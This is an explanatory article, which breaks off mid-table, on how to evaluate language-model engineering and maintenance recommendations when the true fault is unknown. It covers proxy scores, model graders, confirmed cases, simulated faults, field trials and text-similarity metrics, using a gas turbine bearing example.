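# Evaluating engineering recommendations written by language models when there is no ground truth

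## What an engineering recommendation asserts and why there is often no answer key

A language model is a computer program that generates text after learning from a very large body of writing. Engineers now use these models to write recommendations for turbines, bearings, robots, buildings and cloud services. A recommendation tells an engineer or technician what is probably wrong with a system and what to do about it. Companies evaluate recommendations to decide whether to rely on them or which of two models to use.

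The obvious way to evaluate a recommendation is to compare it with the ground truth, meaning the actual fault and the actual effect of an action, established independently of anyone's opinion of the advice. In maintenance, the ground truth is often missing because the machine runs again and nobody finds out what was wrong with it. Evaluators then use substitutes, such as how closely the model's text resembles an engineer's, or the marks that experienced engineers give it.

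### From alert to repair

Lukens and Ali's *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT in the Automation of Maintenance Recommendations* describes how a maintenance recommendation is made and used. Sensors on the equipment send readings to a monitoring centre, where software raises an alert if something looks abnormal. An analyst examines the alert and decides whether to pass it to the plant's maintenance staff. If so, the analyst adds a recommendation, often a series of steps for finding the cause. Someone at the plant then settles on a likely cause and opens a work order, a record that requests or reports a job on a piece of equipment. The plant orders parts and schedules the job, and a technician does the repair. According to *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026), work orders typically contain a description of the issue, the equipment,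 a priority, and the estimated and actual hours of labour.

Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* that fewer than 20% of alarms in the process industry are informative, so the analyst has to filter out most of them. Even a genuine alarm does not identify the fault. A bearing may run hot because the oil is dirty or low, the shaft surface is rough, or the parts are misaligned. A badly calibrated instrument can also produce the same reading when the bearing has no fault.

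One case serves as an example throughout. *Large Language Model Agents as Prognostics and Health Management Copilots*, by Lukens, McCabe and colleagues, uses it in an experiment in automated grading and takes it from the website of the equipment maker GE Vernova. At a power plant in Latin America, monitoring software detected that the temperature of a gas turbine's journal bearing had risen from 215°F to 245°F (101°C to 118°C). A journal bearing is a sleeve in which a shaft turns on a film of oil. The monitoring team reported the rise to the customer, who found that the bearing was out of alignment and corrected it. The temperature then fell to 208°F (97°C).

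The failure mode, meaning the physical part that caused the problem and the condition it was in, is a misaligned bearing. The heat is a symptom, so a technician who treats it, say by increasing the cooling, leaves the fault in place. The case is a favourable example because somebody looked inside, wrote down the cause and watched the temperature afterwards. It comes from marketing material, and Lukens and colleagues describe the collection as "cleaned success stories".

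### Seven claims in one recommendation

An analyst, or a model, might have written this about the turbine (the text is invented):

> The journal bearing temperature has risen from 215°F to 245°F. The probable cause is misalignment, since the other bearings on the same oil supply have stayed cool. Check the sensor and the oil first, then measure the alignment, and realign the bearing if it is misaligned. Do this within two weeks. Do not replace the bearing liner until you know the cause.

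The paragraph makes at least seven claims, and any one of them can fail while others hold.

| Claim | In the example | How it can fail while others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The temperature rose by 30°F | The sensor has drifted and the true rise is smaller, but the bearing is misaligned all the same |
| Cause | Misalignment | The oil is contaminated. The reading is accurate, and checking the oil early was good advice |
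| Evidence | The other bearings have stayed cool | They have warmed too, so the writer reached the right cause on a false ground |
| Action | Realign the bearing | Misalignment is the cause, but the foundation has shifted and the bearing will move again |
| Order of steps | Sensor and oil before alignment | Every check is useful, but the turbine is already stopped and open, so the alignment should come first |
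| Urgency | Within two weeks | The diagnosis is right, but the temperature is climbing daily and the bearing will not last that long |
| What not to do | No new liner before the cause is known | The writer leaves the warning out, and misalignment damages the new liner as well |

General Electric's *Inspection and Maintenance*, a gas turbine manual, contains a real version of the warning about the liner. Technicians must determine and correct the cause of a "wiped" bearing, one whose soft metal lining has smeared from overheating, before they replace the liner. A recommendation could include every step in that procedure and still break the rule by listing the steps in the wrong order.

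Events at the plant settle only some of the seven claims. The inspection established the cause, and the later temperature is good evidence that the repair worked. The sensor data could confirm or refute the remark about the other bearings. But nobody left the bearing unrepaired to see how long it would last, so the two-week deadline remains a judgement. A grader who checks only whether the text names misalignment will pass even a version that says to wait until next year.

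### How the truth goes missing

The turbine's owner found the fault by looking. Much repair work skips that step because replacing a suspect part is cheaper than studying it. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the processor chips Google replaces never receive a full diagnosis. Google sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detects back to their makers for analysis, choosing those that seem worth the effort. The makers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of the chips sent back. Some of these may still be defective, since makers often cannot run the workloads that exposed the trouble. Others were healthy chips from a group in which nobody could identify the bad one.

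Mechanics can also replace the wrong part. *CAMB* (2025), a set of tests for language models on aircraft maintenance, includes a case in which a crew's weather radar showed storms in clear sky. Mechanics replaced the control panel and the transceiver, but the false storms came back. At the next stop, mechanics found burn marks where the antenna meets its drive unit and replaced both, which fixed the problem. The original panel and transceiver turned out to be working. An evaluator who took the first replacements as the answer would have marked the correct diagnosis wrong.

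Even when someone found the cause, the work order may not include it. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) examined records from only one month at one rice-processing plant. A typical entry, for a bearing change on an elevator, reads "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng". The records include costs, quantities and materials, but mostly lack the symptom, the root cause and the action taken. Staff also labeled some bearing replacements preventive and comparable jobs corrective, so the labels do not reliably distinguish breakdowns from routine service.

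In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 16,316 maintenance records from 280 wind turbines. The process left the failure mode unresolved in 21% of them. Some of these records contained only an alarm code or a phrase such as "work completed". Others named a replaced part, which, as the researchers point out, does not establish what condition the part was in. The 21% figure is uncertain, because when one of the researchers checked a sample against the original text, he upheld only 79 of 169 "unresolved" outcomes (46.7%). The rest included records with usable information that the process had discarded, and records of work that involved no failure. Careful reading can therefore recover some of the missing information, but what the technician wrote may differ from what was wrong.

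Routine maintenance causes a related problem. Löwenmark and colleagues found that some notes in their data described maintenance unrelated to any sensor signal. If a plant changes a roller on schedule and the note reads "roller replaced", a model that reports no fault from the vibration data may be right, but its answer will not match the note.

Sometimes more than one recommendation deserves full marks. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who receives an alert about cooling equipment in a data centre and must choose what to inspect: a blocked valve, a closed isolation valve, a slipping belt, or vanes at the wrong angle. There may be only one fault, but several inspections are reasonable before anyone knows what it is. Lukens and colleagues print two ten-step plans for the turbine, both written by a language model. One puts an alignment check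 at step 2, while the other reaches the bearing at step 5, after checks of the lubrication, maintenance records and vibration. They had asked the model for a plan that would find the cause as quickly as possible but also put less invasive steps early, and these aims compete. Which plan is better depends on how hard the bearing is to reach. The facts may also fit two explanations. In a later entry in the radar case, an observer reported that the antenna was scanning three degrees too low, and the analysis did not determine whether the observer was mistaken or the drive unit had a defect.

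Nobody sees the result of an action that the plant did not take. The vendor estimated that the early warning on the turbine avoided about $129,600 in costs, based on average production losses in North America. GE Vernova's *How predictive analytics helped identify a developing generator cooling issue* also reports an estimate of avoided costs. The monitoring team saw temperatures return to the predicted levels after staff cleaned a cooler, but the $50,000 in avoided costs rests on assumptions about a loss that never occurred. The same problem arises when a plant ignores the advice. If the turbine's owner had fitted a new bearing instead of aligning the old one, no later reading could have shown what alignment alone would have done.

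The last difficulty is that the right action depends on facts about the plant that may not be in the text. Löwenmark and colleagues list what analysts draw on when they recommend maintenance: the severity of the fault, the time until the next planned stop, the effect on production, and tacit knowledge of the machines. If the turbine has a planned stop in ten days, "within two weeks" is sensible advice. If the next stop is five months away, following the same advice would require an expensive shutdown. In tests by De Silva and colleagues, removing just a short description of the equipment from the questions lowered the accuracy of three models by 8.6 to 10.2%. A reviewer who sees only the text also lacks these facts, and may grade the advice on false assumptions about the plant.

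### When accuracy is easy to count

None of this troubles a simpler task, which is to classify a fault from a fixed list. Stewart, Hodkiewicz and Li (2023) had models read a technician's observation and assign a failure mode code. Each answer either matches the code that a human annotator attached or does not, and an evaluator can count. The usual summary is the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of the model's labels that are correct and R (recall) is the share of the correct labels that the model found. A version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on annotated examples scored 0.80. The model is long out of date, but the figure has a clear meaning, which a figure for free-text advice seldom has.

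Classification needs labels, which real plants rarely have. Löwenmark and colleagues knew of no public industrial monitoring data with reliable labels for how faults develop, and note that research has relied mainly on laboratory test rigs, where the labels exist. A model that succeeds on a rig may still perform poorly on the noisy, varied data from a working factory.

De Silva and colleagues scored advice in another way, as the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. They built 6,690 questions from 118 expert-written monitoring rules. In most of the questions, the correct option is an action that the experts attached to the rule, and the wrong options come from dissimilar rules. But each attached action was a hypothesis for a technician to verify once the rule fired. Engineers refined the rules over several years, so agreement with them is worth having, but the score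 measures only that agreement, because nobody inspected a machine to check the answer to a particular question.

### Scores that stand in for the truth

The experts' action in such a question is a reference, meaning a text or label that evaluators treat as the right answer, though it may be wrong. Comparing a recommendation with a reference gives a proxy score, a number that people use in place of correctness because they believe the two rise and fall together. An engineer's rating on a five-point scale is also a proxy score, as is a grade from a model judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output.

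The usefulness of a proxy score depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. Validity is how far a rating or score measures what its users take it to measure. Suppose two engineers rate the "completeness" of the turbine plans by counting steps, with full marks for ten. They will agree every time, so the rating is perfectly reliable. But both plans get full marks, as would a ten-step plan for repairing a bicycle, so the rating has no validity as a measure of whether the advice would lead a technician to the misaligned bearing.

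Validity also depends on how someone uses the score. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives a model judge a three-point scale for relevance, with the top mark for statements that directly address risks, failures or practical maintenance. For the turbine, "The oil supply to the bearing is failing" would earn the top mark even though it would be false. The scale may measure relevance well, but it is not a valid measure of correctness, and the judge's instructions sensibly grade factuality separately.

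Löwenmark and colleagues built a system that diagnoses faults on a paper machine and answers analysts' questions in prose. They used a second model to score its diagnoses against analysts' notes, but they write that an objective evaluation of the generated text "is difficult and has not been performed". The text changes from run to run, so nobody can replicate the results exactly. They had no objective metric for the text, few annotations and no true labels, and they knew of no comparable work on factory data of similar complexity. Checking the outputs one by one was slow. They suggest structured reviews by outside experts as "a possible proxy".

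## Recovering the truth where it can be recovered

A review by outside experts is more useful if some of the recommendations have a known right answer, because the evaluator can then check the experts too. These answers come from past cases with a confirmed cause, maintenance notes, deliberately introduced faults, tasks with a fixed list of answers, and following up on the advice technicians receive. Each source takes time or money, and each changes what the evaluation measures.

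### Past cases with a confirmed cause

A confirmed case is a past case in which an inspection, repair or test established the fault, as the customer's inspection established misalignment for the turbine bearing. For that case, the evaluator gives the model the information the monitoring team had when the alert arrived, asks for a recommendation, and compares the cause it names with misalignment.

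Reconstructing what people knew at the time takes most of the effort. Maintenance files mix early observations with later findings, and one leftover sentence about the alignment job would reveal the answer. Sensor data can reveal it too. Löwenmark and colleagues point out that a sudden change in the signals often means that someone has worked on the machine, so a model given readings from after a repair can infer that the repair took place. That would raise the model's score without helping plant staff who want a warning beforehand.

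A published case may also have been in the model's training data, so a model that names misalignment as the cause of the turbine problem may be repeating the vendor's account. Unpublished cases from a plant's own files are safer, but someone who knows the equipment has to go through them, which limits how many an evaluator can collect. If a model finds the cause in 24 of 30 cases, its accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. Thirty cases can therefore expose a poor model but can't reliably distinguish a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time.

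Confirmed cases are also unusual, because plants investigate faults that are expensive or puzzling, and vendors publish the warnings that proved useful. If every case in the test has a fault, a model that always reports a fault will never raise a false alarm. The evaluator therefore needs some alerts that turned out to be harmless. Someone should have inspected those machines too, because a technician opening the bearing and finding it sound is much stronger evidence than nobody reporting a problem.

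### Analysts' notes from a paper machine

Plants usually have far more notes and work orders than confirmed cases. The paper-machine experiment by Löwenmark and colleagues shows in detail what happens when evaluators treat a note as the correct answer.

Each test case was a machine part, such as a roller, with a note attached. A program gave the model vibration recordings from the 50 days before the note, a few at a time. Each recording came with five similar ones from other parts of the machine and analysts' notes on those five. The model could ask for more recordings, or stop and raise an alarm. If the recordings ran out, it had to make a prediction anyway. A second model then judged whether the prediction was correct, given the real note and the number of days between the last recording and the note. The first model never had access to the note.

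The grader marked 92 of 130 predictions correct, but 20 of those were only partly correct, because the model had named the right fault together with another one. The paper gives an accuracy of 71%, which counts the partly correct predictions as correct (92 of 130), and one of 65%, which leaves them out entirely (72 of 110). For a plant that wants a single diagnosis, the relevant figure is 55%, which counts them as wrong (72 of 130).

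Another set of counts does not add up. The paper reports 77 predictions in which the model stopped on its own, 75% of them correct, and 63 in which it ran out of recordings, 67% of them correct. That makes 140 predictions, but there were only 130. The most likely explanation is that 77 should be 67. Then 50 of 67 (75%) and 42 of 63 (67%) would be correct, which gives exactly 92 of 130. However, the paper also gives the share of voluntary stops as 59%, which matches 77 of 130, so the percentage may have been calculated from the wrong count. The researchers infer that the model does better when it raises an alarm on its own, but with groups this small, a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance.

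For comparison, the researchers had a simpler program search the retrieved notes for keywords and take a majority vote. It put 36% of the cases in the right category. Comparing that with 71% favors the language model, because the model could name two faults and still count as correct, while the keyword program had to choose one of five categories. The model's 55% is still well above 36%, although these are slightly different tests, since a grader read the model's prose and the program was scored on whether its category matched.

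The researchers also reviewed ten cases with an experienced analyst, who used the plant's own monitoring system. The grader had marked two of the ten predictions wrong, but the analyst accepted both. In one, the model had found "nothing critical at this moment" and added that any fault might be in the sensor. The grader marked this wrong because the note described maintenance, but the maintenance was a regular scheduled job, and the signals before it showed no bearing fault. The other case involved a similar part and the same job.

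The ten cases were the first in the database, so the correction cannot be extended to the other 120. The analyst's verdict is not ground truth either, because it rests on the signals rather than an inspection of the parts, and an analyst who has already read the model's prediction may be more likely to accept it. It would be better for an analyst to separate scheduled jobs from real faults before anyone runs the model. Löwenmark and colleagues left the routine jobs in partly because they did not want to tailor the test to the model, and sorting the notes in advance would respect that aim.

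All 130 cases had a note, so they cannot show how often the model would raise an alarm on a healthy part. To test this, the researchers used recordings from about the first two and a half weeks after a replacement, when the new part should have been healthy. In 20 such cases, the model raised one false alarm and stopped one other time to report, correctly, that no alarm was necessary. The researchers call this 5% false alarm rate significantly better than that of existing systems, but add that it would rise over longer periods and that direct comparison is difficult.

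One false alarm in 20 healthy parts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. This rate also can't be compared directly with the figure for existing systems, where fewer than 20% of alarms are informative, because it is a share of healthy parts and the other figure is a share of all alarms. If a plant monitors 1,000 parts and 20 have a fault, a model with a 5% rate would raise 49 false alarms on the 980 healthy parts. Even if it also caught all 20 faults, only 20 of its 69 alarms (29%) would be genuine.

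An evaluator cannot enlarge the healthy group by adding parts that have no notes. Löwenmark and colleagues observe that such parts can have early bearing damage or occasional sensor faults that no analyst thought worth noting.

### Faults that someone introduces on purpose

An evaluator who introduces a fault knows the correct diagnosis. An engineer can misalign a shaft on a test rig and record how the bearing temperature changes, or do the same in a simulator by changing a number. Computer networks are especially convenient because engineers can build a working copy in software, break it by entering a wrong setting or shutting down a controller, and let the language model run its own checks.

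A simulator can also show what would have happened under a different decision, which plant records cannot. If two models recommend different repairs, the evaluator can try one, restore the fault and try the other. For the turbine, a simulation could run until the unrepaired bearing failed. That result would be meaningful only if the simulator represented wear well enough.

Someone has to program every fault into the simulator, so it will contain only the faults its builders thought of. Its sensors will drift only if the builders program the drift. The builders also decide how often each fault occurs. If they include every fault equally often, one that technicians see once a decade counts as much as one they see every week.

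Simulating only the operator's report takes far fewer resources. The evaluator picks a fault and has a language model write what an operator might say about it.

### Choosing among 224 malfunctions

Lukens, Bishof and colleagues (2025) built a test this way in *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*. In the earlier experiment with the turbine plans, Lukens had found that expert checking took so much time and money that it held back further work. The new team wanted a test that a program could score.

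One study used a 1998 operator's manual for US Army trucks, which lists 224 malfunctions in 22 vehicle systems. GPT-4.1 wrote 300 observations by imaginary drivers, each based on a malfunction that a program had picked at random. For example, it turned "large quantity of moisture expelled from air reservoirs" into "a lot of water comes out when draining air tanks". An older model, GPT-3.5, then had to identify the malfunction from each observation.

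At first the model listed possible faults in its own words, as in an open chat. The researchers ran it alone and with material from the manual as raw text, cleaned text, or a table organised by malfunction. A model grader found a match with the true malfunction for 98% or more of the observations, but the researchers concluded that the grader nearly always picked one suggestion as a match, whatever the list contained.

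Another score pointed the opposite way. Between 77% and 94% of the suggestions resembled nothing in the manual's list, and the researchers counted these as hallucinations (content that a model makes up). Many of them were sensible. For water in the air tanks, the model suggested worn drain valves or clogged drain lines. Those are possible causes, but the manual lists malfunctions that a driver can notice, so it was the wrong answer key for the question.

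The researchers then gave the model the list and required it to choose only from those malfunctions, so a program could check whether the true one was among its suggestions (five in the published examples). The researchers also added a plain search that found the malfunctions most similar to the observation without using a language model to write an answer.

| Version | Chat: suggestions not in the manual's list | Chat: grader found a match | List: true malfunction among the suggestions | List: grader found a match | List: right vehicle system |
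|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.4% | 99.7% | 69.6% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Model with raw text | 78.6% | 99.0% | 64.3% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Model with cleaned text | 78.3% | 99.0% | 62.3% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Model with table | 77.3% | 98.0% | 57.3% | 84.7% | 90.7% |
| Search only | – | – | 86.3% | 97.3% | 95.7% |

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the percentages matter less than how they changed with the task. In the chat, material from the manual had seemed to help, raising the average word overlap with the true malfunction from 0.25 to about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the list, the same material made the model perform worse, probably because the manual had mainly supplied the right vocabulary, which the list now gave to every version.

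Search did best, but the test probably favoured it. The model that wrote the observations was given the manual's text, and some observations were almost identical to the malfunction's name, such as "cab does not raise" for "Cab Will Not Raise". Real drivers' wording is likely to differ more from the manual's. When an observation described the temperature gauge rising into the red zone, the search missed "Engine Overheats" and the language model found it.

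The list also made the grader's errors measurable. For the version with the table, the grader marked 84.7% of cases as matches, but the true figure was 57.3%. It also ranked the version with cleaned text above the model alone, although the model alone was right more often. These errors would have gone undetected in the open chat, which had no exact match to check against.

Exact scoring required a much narrower question. "Engine Overheats" is a symptom the driver noticed. A model that selects it has found the right page of the manual but has not identified whether the coolant is low or the fan has failed. A similar list for the turbine might include "bearing temperature high", and a model could earn full marks for selecting it without mentioning alignment.

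The task does not test the order of the steps, the urgency or the warnings, and it gives no credit for asking the driver another question. It also cannot show whether a model would recognise a fault missing from the list, because every observation came from a listed malfunction. Lukens and colleagues suggest that naming the right vehicle system may be enough to guide an operator to the right procedure, but it would not be enough to order a part.

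### Auditors' advice as the answer key

A fixed list can also contain recommendations instead of faults. Curcio (2026), in *Retrieval over Reasoning*, tested eight language models on 10,422 energy audits of buildings in New York City. In each audit, a certified auditor had recommended measures to save energy. The models had to predict which of 19 categories the auditor's measures belonged to, and a building could have measures in several categories.

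The auditors' choices, which Curcio calls ground truth, are better described as a reference, because they are opinions about what would save energy, not measurements of what did. So Curcio's finding that the models recommend too much means that they recommend more than the auditor did. They include most of the auditor's measures (high recall) but add many others (low precision).

Suppose an auditor recommends new lighting, boiler controls and pipe insulation for a building, and a model recommends the same three measures plus three more. Measured against the auditor's list, the model has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. The auditor's F1 is 1 by definition. But if two of the three extra measures would also have paid for themselves, the correct list has five measures. Against that list, the model has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.91, while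 the auditor has a precision of 1 and a recall of only 3/5, for an F1 of 0.75. The model gave the better advice, but a benchmark that treats the auditor's list as correct would rank it below the auditor.

The same doubt applies to the improvements. When Curcio let the models look up relevant audit records, F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.20 for every model, mainly because precision improved. Having the models reason explicitly before answering made almost no difference and cost up to 8.4 times as much. But past audit records show a model what auditors usually recommend, so they would raise its agreement with auditors even if the whole profession overlooked some useful measure. The large number of records makes the agreement figure precise, but it doesn't make agreement a better indicator of the energy saved.

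It is also hard to tell what a good score would be. One openly available model reached 0.511 with the looked-up records, and a conventional statistical program reached 0.571. If two auditors who visited the same building would agree at only 0.6, both results are close to the best achievable. People can do badly against an expert answer key, as in the multiple-choice test by De Silva and colleagues, where human respondents picked the keyed answer in 162 of 360 cases (45%). Sending a second auditor to a random sample of the buildings would show how high a score is achievable. To find the truth, the owners would have to install the measures and compare energy use before and after, adjusting for the weather and for changes in how people use the building.

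### Following up the advice

A silent trial tests a model on new cases without letting it influence anyone. The model receives each alert at the same time as the analysts, who work as usual, and its recommendation goes into a file that nobody at the plant reads. Months later, the evaluator compares the file with what the plant found.

This arrangement removes several of the distortions in past cases. The model cannot have read about an outcome that has not happened yet, and the alerts, including false ones, arrive in their real proportions. Wrong advice also does no harm. Löwenmark and colleagues describe a similar setup in which their agents would run in parallel with the analysts. The researchers would accept automated maintenance reports only after analysts had verified them in field tests.

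The main drawback of a silent trial is the wait, which is longest for rare faults. The trial is also limited by gaps in the plant's inspections. If the model reports a fault and the analyst dismisses the alert, probably nobody will inspect the machine. Inspections would be most informative for these disagreements, so the evaluator might pay to have a random sample of them inspected. Because nobody reads the advice, the trial also cannot show whether technicians would have understood it or acted on it.

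Once technicians do read the advice, they tend to check only what they follow. Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations. Technicians follow 100 of them, and the repairs confirm 80 and refute 20. It is tempting to report that the model is right 80% of the time. But nobody knows about the other 100. If all of them were wrong, the model was right in 80 of 200 cases, or 40%. If all of them were right, it was right in 180 of 200, or 90%. In general, with *n* recommendations, *c* confirmed and *u* unchecked,

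*c*/*n* ≤ true rate ≤ (*c* + *u*)/*n*.

The gap between the limits is *u*/*n*, here 50 percentage points. More data of the same kind will not narrow it. With 2,000 recommendations and the same habits, the limits would still be 40% and 90%.

The 80% figure is correct only if the ignored advice was as good as the advice that technicians followed. That is unlikely if technicians are competent, since they will tend to ignore bad advice. But they may also skip good advice because it is expensive or inconvenient, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 80%.

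Checking a small sample of the ignored recommendations can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the evaluator picks 20 of the 100 at random, has someone investigate them, and finds that 10 were right. The best estimate for the ignored group is then 50%, which makes the overall rate (80 + 50)/200, or 65%. Allowing for chance in a sample of 20, the overall rate probably lies between about 54% and 76%, a range less than half as wide as before. The sample has to be random, because results from only the machines that are easy to reach may not hold for the rest.

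These limits assume that "confirmed" means someone established what the fault was. If technicians write "diagnosis correct" only because the machine runs again, even the lower limit of 40% may be too high. If some of the 20 refuted cases were actually unresolved, the upper limit rises above 90%.

Selection also affects comparisons of speed. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a plan for an assistant at the particle physics laboratory CERN, includes a chart of the time to diagnose incidents with and without the assistant. The assistant will appear to slow operators down if they use it mainly for difficult incidents, which take longer to diagnose, and to speed them up if they use it mainly for routine questions.

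### Trials with technicians

Random assignment solves that problem. A computer randomly chooses which technicians or jobs get the model's help, so the two groups differ in skill and difficulty only by chance. The evaluator then compares the results of everyone who was offered the advice, including technicians who ignored it, with those of everyone who was not. This measures the effect of having the advice available, not the quality of individual recommendations. A model that is often wrong could still do well if technicians easily spot its mistakes.

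The best-known trial in this field is Löwhagen, Schwendener and Netland's *Can a troubleshooting AI assistant improve task performance in industrial contexts?* (2025). According to the summary in Skills You Need's *Using AI for Problem-Solving and Troubleshooting*, 19 technicians who diagnose problems in newly built trains worked on 143 tasks, with or without a chatbot that could look up detailed technical information. Those with the chatbot scored significantly higher, overall and on individual tasks. They completed about as many tasks as those without it, so the chatbot improved their solutions but apparently not their speed. Lukens and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that assistants benefit less experienced technicians.

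The summary does not give the size of the improvement, and "significantly" refers only to whether chance could explain it. The number of people also matters more than the number of tasks. A technician who is good at one task tends to be good at the next, so 143 tasks by 19 people contain less information than 143 tasks by 143 people. If each technician works only with or only without the chatbot, statisticians divide the number of tasks by

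1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of tasks per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. Here *m* is about 7.5. If *ρ* were 0.2, an assumed value, the 143 tasks would be worth about 62 independent ones.

Having each technician work both with and without the model avoids much of this loss, because each person's results can be compared with their own. *New workers or new tasks* did this in a laboratory experiment on headsets that display repair instructions in the wearer's field of view. The experiment didn't involve a language model, but its design would suit a test of one. Thirty-four professional naval maintenance workers completed 3,128 subtasks, or 92 each, using both the headset and ordinary instructions on a desktop screen. The drawback is that people learn as they go. If everyone used the model second, practice alone could make it look useful, so a trial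 of this kind should vary the order.

A trial can also run inside normal work. In *AI Advice Depth and Breadth in Technical Customer Support* (2025), Julian Just registered a plan for an experiment with 54 support technicians who solve about 180 problems a week. One part randomly assigns each chat a concise or a detailed chatbot. Another randomly varies whether a technician first receives one suggestion or three, and whether these come only from records of the system where the error occurred or from all related systems. The planned 400 observations for each version should allow a fair comparison.

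The experiment will be less informative about whether the chatbot helps at all. The comparison without AI consists of 400 observations from shortly before the chatbot's introduction, which were not randomly assigned. If the later problems happen to be easier, or a new product release causes a wave of simple faults, the chatbot will look more helpful than it is. Because versions are randomly assigned by chat, the same technician also uses several of them. Someone who learns a solution from a detailed answer on Monday may apply it on Tuesday in a chat with the concise version, which makes the two versions look more alike than they are.

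The choice of outcome needs as much care as the assignment. Just makes resolution time a primary outcome and the quality of the resolution a secondary one. Time is easy to record, but a technician who merely increased the cooling at the turbine might have closed the job within the hour, and a trial that ended there would count this as a success. The evaluator has to check some weeks later whether the same fault has come back.

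## Scoring advice by its similarity to a reference text

Many evaluations rely on similarity scores, which measure how closely a generated text matches a reference, usually what an engineer wrote about the same fault. They use these scores because a program can compute them for a thousand recommendations in minutes, while a trial with technicians takes months.

Most of these scores come from research on translation and summarisation. A good translation has to mean roughly the same as the reference because both start from the same sentence, but two good recommendations for the same alert can differ, as the two plans for the turbine did.

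### Counting shared words

BLEU, a score for machine translation, measures how many of a generated text's word sequences also occur in a reference. It calculates this share separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, counting a repeated sequence at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that BLEU is often near zero even for good text when there is only one reference, and advises using it only with several varied ones.

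ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summaries, uses the longest common subsequence: the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If that series has *L* words, the generated text *c* words and the reference *r* words, then

P = *L*/*c*, R = *L*/*r*, ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P).

Evaluators usually set β to 1, which simplifies the score to 2*L*/(*c* + *r*).

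Suppose the reference for the turbine is "bearing temperature rise due to shaft misalignment", and a model writes "bearing temperature rise due to low oil". Both texts have seven words and share the first five, so precision, recall and ROUGE-L are all 5/7, or about 0.71. Another model writes "misaligned coupling is heating the journal bearing". A coupling joins two shafts, so this is nearly the same diagnosis as the reference. But of its seven words, only "bearing" appears in the reference, so it scores 1/7, or about 0.14, a fifth of the score for the wrong diagnosis.

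BLEU ranks the answers in the same order. The oil answer matches the reference on 5 of 7 single words, 4 of 6 word pairs, 3 of 5 three-word sequences and 2 of 4 four-word sequences, which gives a score of 0.61. The coupling answer shares no word pairs with the reference, so it scores zero.

METEOR allows more variation in wording because it also matches synonyms and words with the same stem. *Multi-view Phase-aware Pedestrian-Vehicle Incident Reasoning Framework with Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a version of it for descriptions of road incidents. This version combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 10PR/(R + 9P), which gives recall far more weight, and multiplies the result by 1 − 0.5(chunks/matches)³, where a chunk is an unbroken run of matching words in the same order in both texts. For the coupling answer, "misaligned" now matches "misalignment", which raises the combined precision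 and recall from 1/7 to 2/7. But the two matching words appear in opposite orders in the two texts, so they form two chunks, and the penalty halves the score back to 0.14. The oil answer still scores 0.71.

### Comparing meanings with embeddings

Other scores use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a word or a text, such that related meanings tend to have similar lists. The usual measure of how alike two lists **u** and **v** are is their cosine similarity,

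cos(**u**, **v**) = Σ*uᵢvᵢ* / (√Σ*uᵢ*² · √Σ*vᵢ*²).

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

An evaluator can embed each text as a whole and compare the two embeddings. BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) instead compares the texts word by word. It gives each word or word fragment an embedding that also reflects the sentence around it. For every word in the reference, it finds the most similar word in the generated text, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Matching each word in the generated text to the reference in the same way gives the precision, and the two combine into an F1 score.

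BERTScore helps with paraphrases because it can match different words with similar meanings, such as "imported" and "foreign". When the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range, because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the average score *b* of random pairs of sentences and rescaling each score to (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If random pairs averaged 0.75, a score of 0.80 would become 0.20. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems, but it keeps readers from mistaking a poor score of 0.80 for 80% correct.

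### Cloud incidents and the "A due to B" problem

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows how these scores behave on diagnoses of real cloud incidents. The researchers collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause or the fix, then asked eight language models to write both. The references were the causes and fixes the companies had published.

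On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' BERTScores for root causes were all between 77 and 83. Within any one service, the best and worst models were only 2.0 to 4.2 points apart. For fixes, the gap was 6.3 to 7.5 points.

The researchers also read three models' answers to 125 incidents and judged whether each agreed with the reference. They accepted 99 of 375 root causes (26.4%) and 97 of 375 fixes (25.9%). Most of the accepted answers lacked detail, and only seven root causes matched the reference precisely. The table compares these counts with the models' scores, averaged over the five services.

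| Task | Model | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Accepted, of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | GPT-4.1 | 80.9 | 13.9 | 34 |
| Root cause | Qwen3-32B | 80.8 | 14.0 | 32 |
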